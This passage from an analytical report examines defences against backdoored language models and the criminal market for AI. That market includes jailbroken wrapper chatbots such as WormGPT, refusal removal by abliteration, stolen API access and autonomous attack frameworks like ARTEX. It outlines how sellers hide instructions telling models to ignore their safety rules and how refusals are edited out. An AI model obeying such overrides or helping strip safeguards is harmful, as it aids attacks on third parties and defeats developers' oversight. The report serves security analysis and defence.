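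Standard safety training can also make a backdoor harder to detect, as adversarial training did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour, rather than searching for inputs that cause it, and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

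*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a method for training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Once developers know the trigger, they can write clean examples that contain it and train the model on them to counter the backdoor.

All of these methods use computing power and can weaken a model's other abilities, and a model that passes a test afterwards may still have the backdoor. The surest remedy is to replace the model. A firm whose copy was tampered with can go back to the original cheaply, but a developer that accidentally poisoned its own model has to find the bad data and train again, possibly from the start.

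### Limiting what the model may do

Because no check on data or weights is complete, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a model does in use. This doesn't require knowing what triggers a backdoor. These controls are ordinary security practice, and they also help against prompt injection and unintentional mistakes.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need permission to install programs or read the company's passwords. Least privilege limits the damage from any backdoor, but somebody has to work out the permissions for each task, and agents with little access can do less.

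Isolation means running the agent in a separate environment, often called a sandbox, where it can't reach other files or computers. If the sandbox can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, a command that downloads a program from an attacker's server will fail. Kaplan's altered model would be harder to stop this way, because it sent stolen data through an email tool the user had given it. The firm would also have to limit who the agent could email.

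The software can require a person's approval before risky actions, such as deleting data or running a downloaded program. This works only if the person reads the request and can recognise a bad one. Installing software often involves downloading and running a script, so an attacker's command could look routine during an installation. People who have to approve dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them. It is better to request approval rarely, and to show plainly what the command will do and where it will connect. Another program can also screen commands, though it will make mistakes too.

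None of this stops a payload that stays within the model's normal task. Mada's altered models added a line to code they had been asked to repair, and a chatbot can quietly favour one company without using any tools. Code review and testing can catch the inserted code. To detect biased advice, a user has to compare the answer with other sources.

### Standards and legal duties

Most official guidance on poisoning is voluntary. For example, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives developers, buyers and regulators common terms for attacks and describes known defences and their limits, but it isn't a standard that a company can pass or fail.

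*AI Data Security* gives more practical advice, though it creates no legal duty. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published it in May 2025 with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record where data came from, verify it with checksums and have trusted parties sign any revisions. It also covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. The advice suits a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own records better than a developer that collects billions of web pages, most of which have no trusted version to sign.

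Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The article also names model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of the pre-trained components used in training. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a particular scanner, which is understandable given how quickly the methods change, but this leaves open how much protection is enough.

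Article 15 also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. That duty should cover an intruder who alters the weights, but it less clearly covers poisoned text that the developer collected from the public web.

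## What the criminal market sells, and how large it is

Criminals can use AI to attack other people's computers without poisoning a model. Criminal AI services sell access to a model or AI tool for use in crime. They nearly always start from an existing model, and their operators work around its safety rules, steal someone's access to it, or just rename it.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a review by a security company, describes this market as volatile and full of hype. Some services are useful to criminals, while others are just public models sold at inflated prices. The table sorts the goods by what the buyer gets. Most of the prices come from sellers' advertisements, including several in Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), so they are asking prices and not necessarily what anyone paid.

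| What the buyer gets | What lies underneath | Who pays to run the model | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot advertised as unrestricted | Usually a jailbroken commercial model, or an open-weight model with special instructions | The seller, unless the seller's own access is stolen or free | $8 to $300 a month, with some offers up to $700 |
| An open-weight model with its refusals removed | A public model that somebody has retrained or edited | The user, who needs a powerful computer or a rented server | Free to download |
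| A stolen account or API key, or resold access | The ordinary commercial model | The account's owner, or a company that gave away free credits | From 10 cents for an account; resold access at 65 to 90 percent off |
| A deepfake or scam service | Models that generate faces, voices or text | Usually the seller | Some are free; reliable prices are scarce |
| An automated attack tool | Agent software connected to a model | The buyer, or the owner of a stolen key | Free to $100 a month |

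### Chatbots sold as hacking software

The simplest product is a wrapper around an existing model. The seller sets up a website or a bot on the messaging app Telegram that passes each customer's request to the model, with hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules. The customer sees the answer under the seller's brand.

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. They found that most services relied on jailbreaks of commercial models, and found no home-grown models running on criminals' own equipment. Training a competitive model takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, so exploiting one that a legitimate company has already paid for is much cheaper.

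Sellers often claim to run or train their own models. The operator of Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, says the service runs an uncensored model on local equipment. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined it and concluded that it very probably forwarded requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. The operator of MessiahGPT claims to have trained a model from scratch with no safety training. Trellix could not verify this. MessiahGPT charges $8 a month after 50 free questions, which is hard to reconcile with the cost of training a large model.

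Some customers don't even get a working jailbreak. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University, which found sellers offering general-purpose models as specialised hacking AI for $60 to $700. The researchers obtained the leaked source code of one such service and found an open-weight Mistral model that retold publicly available security articles. The model had a system prompt to act as an AI without restrictions. Two advertised features, automatic network scanning and generating viruses that change their own form, did not exist.

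More than 4,000 people had registered with this service, but only about 200 had bought access. An experienced attacker would soon notice that the scanner was missing, so a product like this probably depends on beginners who can't judge what they are buying.

### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT, the best-known brand in this market, has been the name of many unrelated products. Accounts of when the original launched range from March to July 2023. Its creator reportedly built it on GPT-J, the open model that Mithril Security altered for its PoisonGPT demonstration. He claimed to have trained it further on malware, descriptions of security flaws and phishing templates. Krebs on Security (2023) reported licence prices of €500 to €5,000, far higher than those of most successors. The creator closed the project in August 2023 after heavy press coverage.

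The publicity that led to the product's closure also made its name valuable. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the name, and thought it extremely unlikely that any were connected to the original. The operators of one website were seeking investment in a new model and claimed to have already raised more than $3 million from 147 people, a figure the researchers doubted.

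The newer products are built on other models. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) describes two that the security company Cato Networks found on a criminal forum. One was a wrapper around xAI's chatbot Grok, and the other used Mistral AI's model Mixtral. Rapid7 says that current versions of WormGPT are often wrappers like these and share no code with the original.

One of them, which Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. The developers did not reveal which model it used. When Unit 42 asked it for a program to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, it wrote a basic one that worked, so it was not a complete fraud. But lifetime access cost less than five months at the monthly rate, which suggests that the sellers didn't expect to pay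 for customers' use for very long.

In February 2026, a member of a criminal forum published what they said was the user database of a WormGPT website, with the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 users. The operators have not confirmed the breach, but a sample of the data looked consistent with real records (Zimmermann, *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*). SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no verifiable link between the site and the original developer, and thinks such sites are probably either wrappers or scams that take the money and provide nothing.

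If the data are genuine, many people gave their details to a site called WormGPT, though some may have been researchers or merely curious rather than paying customers. If about 5 percent had paid, as in the service that Positive Technologies examined, there would have been roughly 950 buyers. This is only a rough indication of how far registrations can exceed sales, because the two sites may have worked quite differently.

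### Open-weight models without refusals

A criminal with some technical knowledge can avoid these sellers by downloading an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways people make such models. They can train a model on harmful answers, or on ordinary data with every refusal deleted. A newer method, called abliteration, needs no further training. It relies on the finding that a model's refusals depend on a particular direction in its internal activity. Editing the model so that it can no longer represent that direction largely removes its ability to refuse.

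Users who run an open-weight model themselves have to pay for the computing power, but no provider can read their requests or close their accounts. These models are also good enough for many purposes. Antipov reports an estimate from the Positive Technologies study that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months.

Lin and colleagues searched for uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. They identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. Most of the count is therefore probably right by the researchers' own definition, though a sample of that size could miss an error rate of up to about 3.5 percent.

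However, that definition is very broad, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without training it to refuse requests. Researchers and companies use such models as a starting point for their own products, so the number of models (11,598) and the number of downloads don't measure crime.

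Direct evidence of criminal use was much scarcer. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. They also examined 188 web applications, 52 of which used such models. Some of these applications helped with hacking or malicious code, but many offered uncensored chat or erotic role-play, and some of the role-play involved child abuse.

Listings may be few because criminals have little reason to buy what they can get for free. Experienced forum members were already giving newcomers instructions for building their own substitutes for WormGPT. As more people follow them, the market for criminal chatbots could shrink even as criminals use AI more.

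### Stolen and resold access

Criminals who want the most capable models usually need access to a commercial service. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that this access comes mainly from stolen accounts and from free credits that resellers obtain through fake registrations. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security.

The theft usually starts with malware that searches a computer for passwords, session cookies and API keys. API keys are especially convenient because software can use them directly.

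Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals had released on Telegram in August 2026 as a free sample to attract subscribers. It contained 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 computers. Session cookies were more common. The data included 561 for Anthropic's services, from 404 computers, and 164 of them had not expired. Some of those 164 may not have let a thief in, because the owner's employer may have blocked them. The criminals may have removed the most valuable keys before giving the data away.

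Prices vary with what a buyer can do with the account. Stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents, according to a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, reported by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*. Trellix found a trader offering to buy Claude session cookies in bulk for 50 cents to $35 each. The trader offered the most for expensive subscriptions with most of their usage allowance left. ReliaQuest, another security company, saw a seller ask $140, and later up to $600, for accounts intended for verified security teams. Forum members wanted these because too many of their requests would be refused on an ordinary account.

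The other source of supply is free credit. Kirk describes one reseller that collected $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to provide cheap access to Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that the reseller had nearly 900 active users. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempted registrations in a month, from 251 internet addresses, at an AI video company that offered free trials.

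These resellers often advertise discounts of 70 to 90 percent. Many of their customers may just want cheap AI, and some are probably in China, where people can't buy access to the leading American models directly. The number of customers is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers.

Victims can lose large sums. Okta mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and another organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. These cases are not typical, and the thieves earn less than their victims lose. If a reseller offers access at 80 percent off, $25,000 worth of use brings in $5,000 at most.

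### How MONST3R-AI makes victims pay

MONST3R-AI is an automated attack tool that runs on other people's AI accounts. Pogorelec describes how it works, based on research by the security company Bitsight. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys in a control panel, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. An AI agent then looks for ways into those systems. The seller provides the software but no model, so the model's provider bills the key's owner.

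Suppose, for example, that examining one target uses $5 worth of a model's time, and that a buyer pays $50 for a stolen key that works until it has run up $5,000 in charges. The buyer can examine 1,000 targets for 5 cents each. At that price, the buyer can afford to try almost anyone, even if nearly every attempt fails, whereas at $5 each it would make sense to examine only promising targets. The $5,000 limit could also help the buyer keep the charges low enough that the key's owner doesn't notice them.

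The seller claimed the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, a number from the seller's own dashboard that Bitsight could not verify. A finding may also be a minor fault that gives an attacker no way in. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, which is reasonable when each attempt costs the buyer so little.

A stolen key gives access to the same model, which may still refuse requests, so Pogorelec's claim that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training seems too strong. The key mainly hides who is making the requests, because the provider's records show a real customer's account. The high prices for security teams' accounts suggest that refusals remain a problem for criminals with stolen access.

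### Deepfakes and attack tools

Deepfake services help with fraud more than with breaking into computers. Rapid7 lists face swaps, cloned voices, forged documents and complete packages for passing the remote identity checks used when opening an account. Kaiser described one product whose seller claims a 92 percent success rate against such checks, and an AI call centre that works in 25 languages and adds background office noise. Nobody appears to have verified these claims independently. But fraudsters can quickly find out whether a fake face gets an account approved, so useless products may be harder to keep selling here than in the chatbot trade.

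Advertisements for attack tools are harder to judge. The seller of APEX AI claims that the tool can take a company's web address and plan an entire attack, ending in ransomware, with the exact commands for each step. Trellix could not confirm this. The first advertisement offered software for buyers to run themselves. A later one, probably related, offered access through a website for $100 a month, and described the product as ordinary AI that required a customer who knew how to use it for serious work.

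Sellers also add AI to older products. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an advertisement for an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a long-established attack-simulation program that criminals also use, with a connection to Claude. Sophos thinks such features mainly add convenience and automation, and notes that sellers use AI to make their products stand out. A count of "AI attack tools" may therefore include a lot of ordinary hacking software.

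### No sign of poisoning for sale

Poisoning does not seem to be an established product. Rapid7's review, Kaiser's four categories of goods and Trellix's examples include no service that poisons training data or plants backdoors in models for customers. Despite its name, the reseller Poison Claude is the business Kirk found selling cheap access through Amazon credits.

This evidence is fairly weak, because none of the three describes a search for poisoning services, and a private deal might never appear on a forum. Still, poisoning would be hard to sell, because customers could rarely tell whether they had got what they paid for, whereas a stolen account works immediately.

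### What the forum counts measure

Estimates of the market's size mostly come from counting what people write on forums. Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45 percent, but mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7 percent. Jailbreaking remained the largest AI topic, and mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Criminals' interest seems to be shifting from products like WormGPT to models they can adapt themselves.

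The same research also shows the limits of counting posts. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent, probably in part because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels, while talk about AI rose by 45 percent. Neither figure measures the change in the number of attacks. Post counts also don't reflect tone. Mentions of "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI, more than doubled, but skilled forum members use the phrase as an insult.

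*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found AI mentioned much less often in nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. The study searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 0.40 percent of the posts and 0.27 percent of the comments contained one. ChatGPT appeared 375 times, compared with 109 times for WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar brands combined.

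These percentages probably understate current interest, because the data start in February 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out. After its release, posts and comments mentioning AI rose from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. Most were in one community devoted to hacking, where AI came up in about 1 percent of the material. The communities for bank fraud and money laundering together had eight mentions in the whole period. The study covers what fraudsters discuss rather than what they buy, because Sundriyal and colleagues excluded marketplaces and Dread doesn't host sales itself.

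The growth Bitsight reported is compatible with the low share on Dread, because discussion of a subject can grow quickly and still be a small part of the total. The two studies also covered different forums and periods.

### Surges from a small base

Halcyon reported a far larger increase, from 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December to 1,486 in February, or more than 3,800 percent. The percentage is so high partly because the December count was low, at about one post for every three of the 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets Halcyon covered. If it had found 380 posts that month, the same February count would have been an increase of 291 percent. Two months are also too few to distinguish a lasting change from a burst of advertising, in which a handful of sellers may post the same offer many times.

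Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* reports that the security company Flashpoint found another jump, from November to December 2025. December, the high point in Flashpoint's comparison, was the low point in Halcyon's. The two may have counted different things in different places, but neither percentage should be taken as the growth rate of the whole market.

Yearly comparisons are less sensitive to one unusual month than monthly ones. CNews' *RED Security* (2026) cites the Russian security company RED Security as saying that the number of advertisements for AI attack and fraud tools on underground forums grew about fivefold in a year. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), based on more than 7,400 posts, found at least seven forums with threads devoted to preparing and carrying out attacks with AI. Both interest and supply seem to have grown, though it is unclear by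 how much.

| What researchers count | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | What forum members are talking about | A few people may write most of them, and closed channels are missing |
| Listings | What sellers offer and how much they ask | Sellers repeat advertisements and invent features |
| Registered accounts | How many times somebody signed up | Many never pay, and some belong to researchers |
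| Paying customers | How many people wanted the product enough to buy it | The product may not work |
| Revenue | How much money the trade makes | Sellers rarely reveal it, and victims' bills are much larger |

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the threats they count. The numbers are still useful, because these companies have some of the best access to criminal forums. Their commercial interest probably affects which numbers they headline more than it affects the counts themselves. Findings that make the threat look smaller are easier to trust because they go against that interest. One example is the discovery by Positive Technologies that a supposed hacking AI was retelling public articles. University researchers have no products to sell, but they can also choose a definition that produces a large number, as in the count of 11,598 uncensored models.

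### A small trade in chatbots, a larger one in access

There seems to be no well-founded estimate of the market's total revenue. The leaked service had about 200 paying customers. If each had paid once, at between $60 and $700, it would have taken in $12,000 to $140,000, though its actual prices are unknown and repeat payments could have raised the total. The service also shows that a seller can make money from a product that barely does anything, since an open-weight model costs nothing to download.

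Stolen access is probably worth more than the branded chatbots. A reseller offering 80 percent off could have taken in up to $120,000 from the $600,000 in credits lost through a single stolen key, nearly as much as the highest estimate for the entire chatbot service. The branded chatbots get much of the publicity, but each has hundreds, or perhaps low thousands, of known customers. These sales figures exclude criminals who run a free model on their own computers.

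## Whether the trade lowers the skill that attacks need

Even a small trade could do a lot of harm if it let people who can't hack carry out serious attacks. The argument that it does this has four premises:

1. The tools work.
2. People without technical skill can operate them.
3. Lack of skill was what had kept those people from attacking.
4. Nothing as good was already free.

If all four are true, attacks should become more numerous or more damaging. If only the last is false, AI still lowers the skill that attacks need, but shutting down the sellers would change little.

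### ARTEX and Cairn

The best evidence that AI attack tools work comes from ARTEX, a free attack framework. A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The developer says it was meant for learning, research and authorised security testing.

The user gives the framework a target and a goal in ordinary language. The agents then make a plan, look for weaknesses and test possible ways in (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). They share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so they can work around the clock with little supervision.

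ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user has to connect one from another company. Attackers have mostly chosen DeepSeek's Flash models, according to the FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026). The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low price and apparent lack of safeguards against such work. It adds that some intrusions took under three hours to go from the first targeting to privileged access, which gives an attacker powers that ordinary users lack.

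One of the two main cases in the alert is a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms in late September and early October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), citing research by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services. At one bank, the attacker got in through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

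The attacks affected far fewer customers elsewhere. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The attacks targeted at least nine banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), but two firms account for about 97 percent of the roughly 67,000 victims in the FBI's total.

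The other main case involved ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX in a campaign against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of their systems. The FBI says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise's backup service. YAC News describes the same number as attempted sign-ins, so 2,250 is better read as the number of customers at risk than as the number of break-ins.

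ARTEX's design drew partly on Cairn, another free framework from China. Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, according to research by Palo Alto Networks that Sabin cites. Google also found that hackers used Cairn during an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.

These cases show that the frameworks can work against real organisations, but not how often they fail. The FBI recorded cases in which security software blocked attempts to reach more important computers. The tools are also easy to notice. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour. Being easy to notice matters less to a thief who needs only a few hours than to a spy who wants to stay for months.

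### Who has used them

The FBI says that ARTEX enables "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once, but neither of the alert's two main cases is confirmed to be the work of a beginner.

| User | What they did | What is known about their skill |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker in South Korea | Used ARTEX to steal data from financial firms | Unclear, with signs pointing both ways |
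| Storm-0940 | Used ARTEX in the ConnectWise campaign | A state-sponsored hacking group |
| Vapor Panda | Used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days | An established espionage group |
| Groups that Amazon observed | Used ARTEX to steal access to AI models | Several groups with links to China, able to run sustained operations |
| The Cairn users | Carried out 25 operations | Chinese speakers, with little published about their ability |

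The attacker in the South Korean case comes closest to the beginner in the argument. The attacker left AI session records in publicly accessible online folders and had used the same tools to write a CV. The CV suggests that the attacker may be a 26-year-old who studied at a Chinese university, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises BleepingComputer's reporting. The records also contained a birth date in 2007, which would make the person a teenager. CrowdStrike cannot confirm that the suspect was the attacker, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026).

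The attacker left records exposed, but skilled people can be careless too. The attacker had also set up servers, connected ARTEX to one model and used two others with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CrowdStrike, quoted by Coker, said the AI tools worked "alongside traditional offensive capabilities". The attacker probably knew more than a complete beginner, though perhaps much less than members of a state hacking group.

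The other ARTEX users in the table look more experienced. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on several high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, which also supplied the FBI's details of the ConnectWise case. The figure may therefore describe state-backed hackers' results, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a beginner would succeed.

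However, this list is biased toward groups that security companies already follow, because those are easier to identify. A beginner who succeeded might stay unknown, and one who failed would rarely appear in a public report.

### What forum members gained from AI

The main evidence against the argument comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas examined what members of criminal forums said about using AI. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept 97,895 discussions that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

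Two researchers then read 3,203 of these discussions closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that software had identified. They used a language model to pick the remaining 2,603 for their talk of AI-assisted coding and hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The language model picked longer and more detailed discussions than the random selection did, but Hughes and colleagues say that relying on them alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Most forum members who used AI used it for other things, such as filling spam websites or running fake social media accounts.

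The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used criminal chatbots to learn to hack or to make working tools. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future. People who tried them often reported that the code was unusable without a lot of expert guidance. The apparent developer of one product called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

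People who could already program got more out of AI. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But another warned that someone who doesn't understand code won't know which part has broken, and would struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. When a member posted instructions for using AI to disguise malware, a more experienced one replied that a security analyst would celebrate if criminals made the next generation of malware this way.

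Beginners also had an easier option, because criminals already sell ready-made attack scripts, or give them away once they become less effective. Someone who only wants to run an attack can use one of these without writing any code, so they may not need an AI that helps write it.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. By then Claude was widely used for coding, but mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results.

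This is good evidence about people who talk on open forums but weaker evidence about criminals in general, because professional groups often use private channels and someone with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The researchers cite a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI to make them faster but took 19 percent longer with it.

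People who succeed may keep quiet about it, but the researchers argue that useful methods tend to spread. If AI had turned beginners into capable hackers, other members would have sold guides, customised tools and technical support. The researchers did see such activity around spam and fake accounts, where AI made a real difference. This argument works well for methods that thousands of people could use, but a few beginners may still have succeeded and told nobody.

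### Whether ARTEX changes the picture

The study and the FBI alert don't directly conflict, because the forum data end 16 days before ARTEX came out. And Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had gained new abilities, while most of the FBI's evidence concerns break-ins by people whose previous ability is unknown or who were already skilled.

An attack framework may well help beginners more than a chatbot does. Forum members complained that to use a chatbot they had to know what to ask and how to correct the answer. A framework chooses the next step itself, runs it and tries something else if it fails. Jailbreaks for the leading commercial models had also become a nuisance because they often worked for only a few days, while ARTEX users can connect a model that refuses fewer requests. The models have also improved, and Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open-weight models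 were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities".

Other people have translated ARTEX, adapted it and offered a paid version, which is some of the activity that Hughes and colleagues expected to see around a useful tool. This suggests that many people want ARTEX, but the demand may come largely from experienced hackers and legitimate security testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a count of more than 1,400 installations visible on the internet. People had used at least a tenth of these alongside other malicious tools. Those users probably had some experience, but it is unclear how experienced the others were.

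Repeating the forum study with data from August onwards would be a much better test. If ARTEX has changed what beginners can do, complaints about unusable results should become less common, and people with no earlier record of hacking should begin to describe successful attacks.

### Trials and cases of beginners

A controlled trial could measure more directly how much a model helps attackers. Meta ran one in 2024 with 62 volunteers from its staff, half experienced in attacking computer systems and half not. Each volunteer tried a practice attack using only the internet, then a similar attack using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

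That result is weak evidence about beginners today. A trial with 31 beginners could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the model is now far behind the best available. The model also answered questions like a chatbot instead of carrying out the attack. A more useful trial would randomly assign beginners either a current attack framework or the best ready-made tools without AI, and measure how many could complete a whole attack on a realistic, defended network. Comparing the framework with no tools would exaggerate its effect, because real beginners can already get scripts.

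Individual cases show that unskilled people can at least make malware with AI. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used public chatbots to create a program resembling ransomware. The police reported no damage from it. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal in the UK who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build or repair its harder parts without Claude.

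The Anthropic case supports the argument more strongly, because this person had something to sell and could pass the benefit on to others. But skilled programmers were already selling ransomware, so the case shows that AI let one more person become a supplier, not that it let customers do something new. Neither case shows how many other people have tried and failed.

### More targets for people who can already hack

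Attacks could increase even if no beginner ever learned to use these tools. The number of break-ins depends on how many attackers there are, how many targets each one tries and how often they succeed:

$$\text{break-ins} = \text{attackers} \times \text{targets per attacker} \times \text{success rate}$$

In an invented example, 100 skilled attackers each try 10 targets a month and succeed 5 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if a new tool brings in 1,000 beginners, or if it only lets the skilled attackers try more targets.

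| Effect of the tool | Who attacks | Targets each per month | Success rate | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 skilled attackers | 10 | 5% | 50 |
| It brings in beginners | 100 skilled attackers and 1,000 beginners | 10 | 5% for the skilled, 0.5% for beginners | 100 |
| It saves skilled attackers time | 100 skilled attackers | 100 | 2.5% | 250 |

In the last row, the skilled attackers succeed half as often as before, perhaps because the agents are careless or noisy, but still break into five times as many places. Beginners could equally account for more of the break-ins if there were enough of them. A rise in attacks therefore can't show by itself that the tools have lowered the skill required.

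The known cases fit the time-saving explanation better. Vapor Panda's campaign averaged about 18 organisations a day. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before. Amazon found that attackers now use such frameworks for sustained operations with very little human involvement, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Before ARTEX, Anthropic described an espionage group that used AI mainly to coordinate ordinary hacking tools, though Hughes and colleagues note that critics pointed to a high failure rate.

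People between beginners and experts, who understand the basics of hacking but lack the patience or knowledge for a long intrusion, may gain more than either group. The South Korean attacker could be an example. If so, ARTEX lowered the skill needed for that series of attacks, though the attacker still needed some.

### Why skill was not the only obstacle

The argument also assumes that many people would attack if they knew how. Hughes and colleagues think this overrates the importance of technical skill. Much of cybercrime is already sold as services: one person rents out infected computers, another sells access to a company's network, and customers buy whatever they can't do themselves. The harder parts of running such a business are often administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out without being caught.

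Forum members had the same trouble after AI coding became common in 2026. The researchers saw people announce that they had finished a software project with AI and then complain that they couldn't make money from it, since they still had no customers.

The South Korean attacker may have run into this problem too. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the motive was money, but the records contained no specific plan for profiting from the banks' data, according to Bot Mutiny. The attacker asked Claude to suggest Telegram groups where stolen Korean data could be sold. An AI can suggest groups, but the seller still has to avoid the police and find a buyer who will pay.

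Learning to hack also has a social side that a chatbot doesn't replace. Many newcomers join forums for company and status as much as for instruction. Hughes and colleagues quote members who were annoyed to find AI-written posts there.

Some attackers, though, care little about money or the company of others. Someone who wants to embarrass a former employer doesn't need to launder anything, and may have been held back mainly by not knowing how to get in. A framework could matter more to such people than to anyone trying to build a criminal business. They may also be less likely to discuss it on a forum.

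### Free copies and the paid market

The claim that nothing as good was already free is the weakest part of the case against the trade. ARTEX was free, and there is better evidence of its success than there is for the paid products whose features researchers could not verify. Ready-made scripts and open-weight models were free before ARTEX was.

People kept using ARTEX after the original was withdrawn. On 8 October, after reports of the South Korean attacks, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The public GitHub page disappeared at about the same time. But people had already copied the code, and researchers at ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions, according to YAC News. The FBI also mentions a paid edition, ARTEX PRO.

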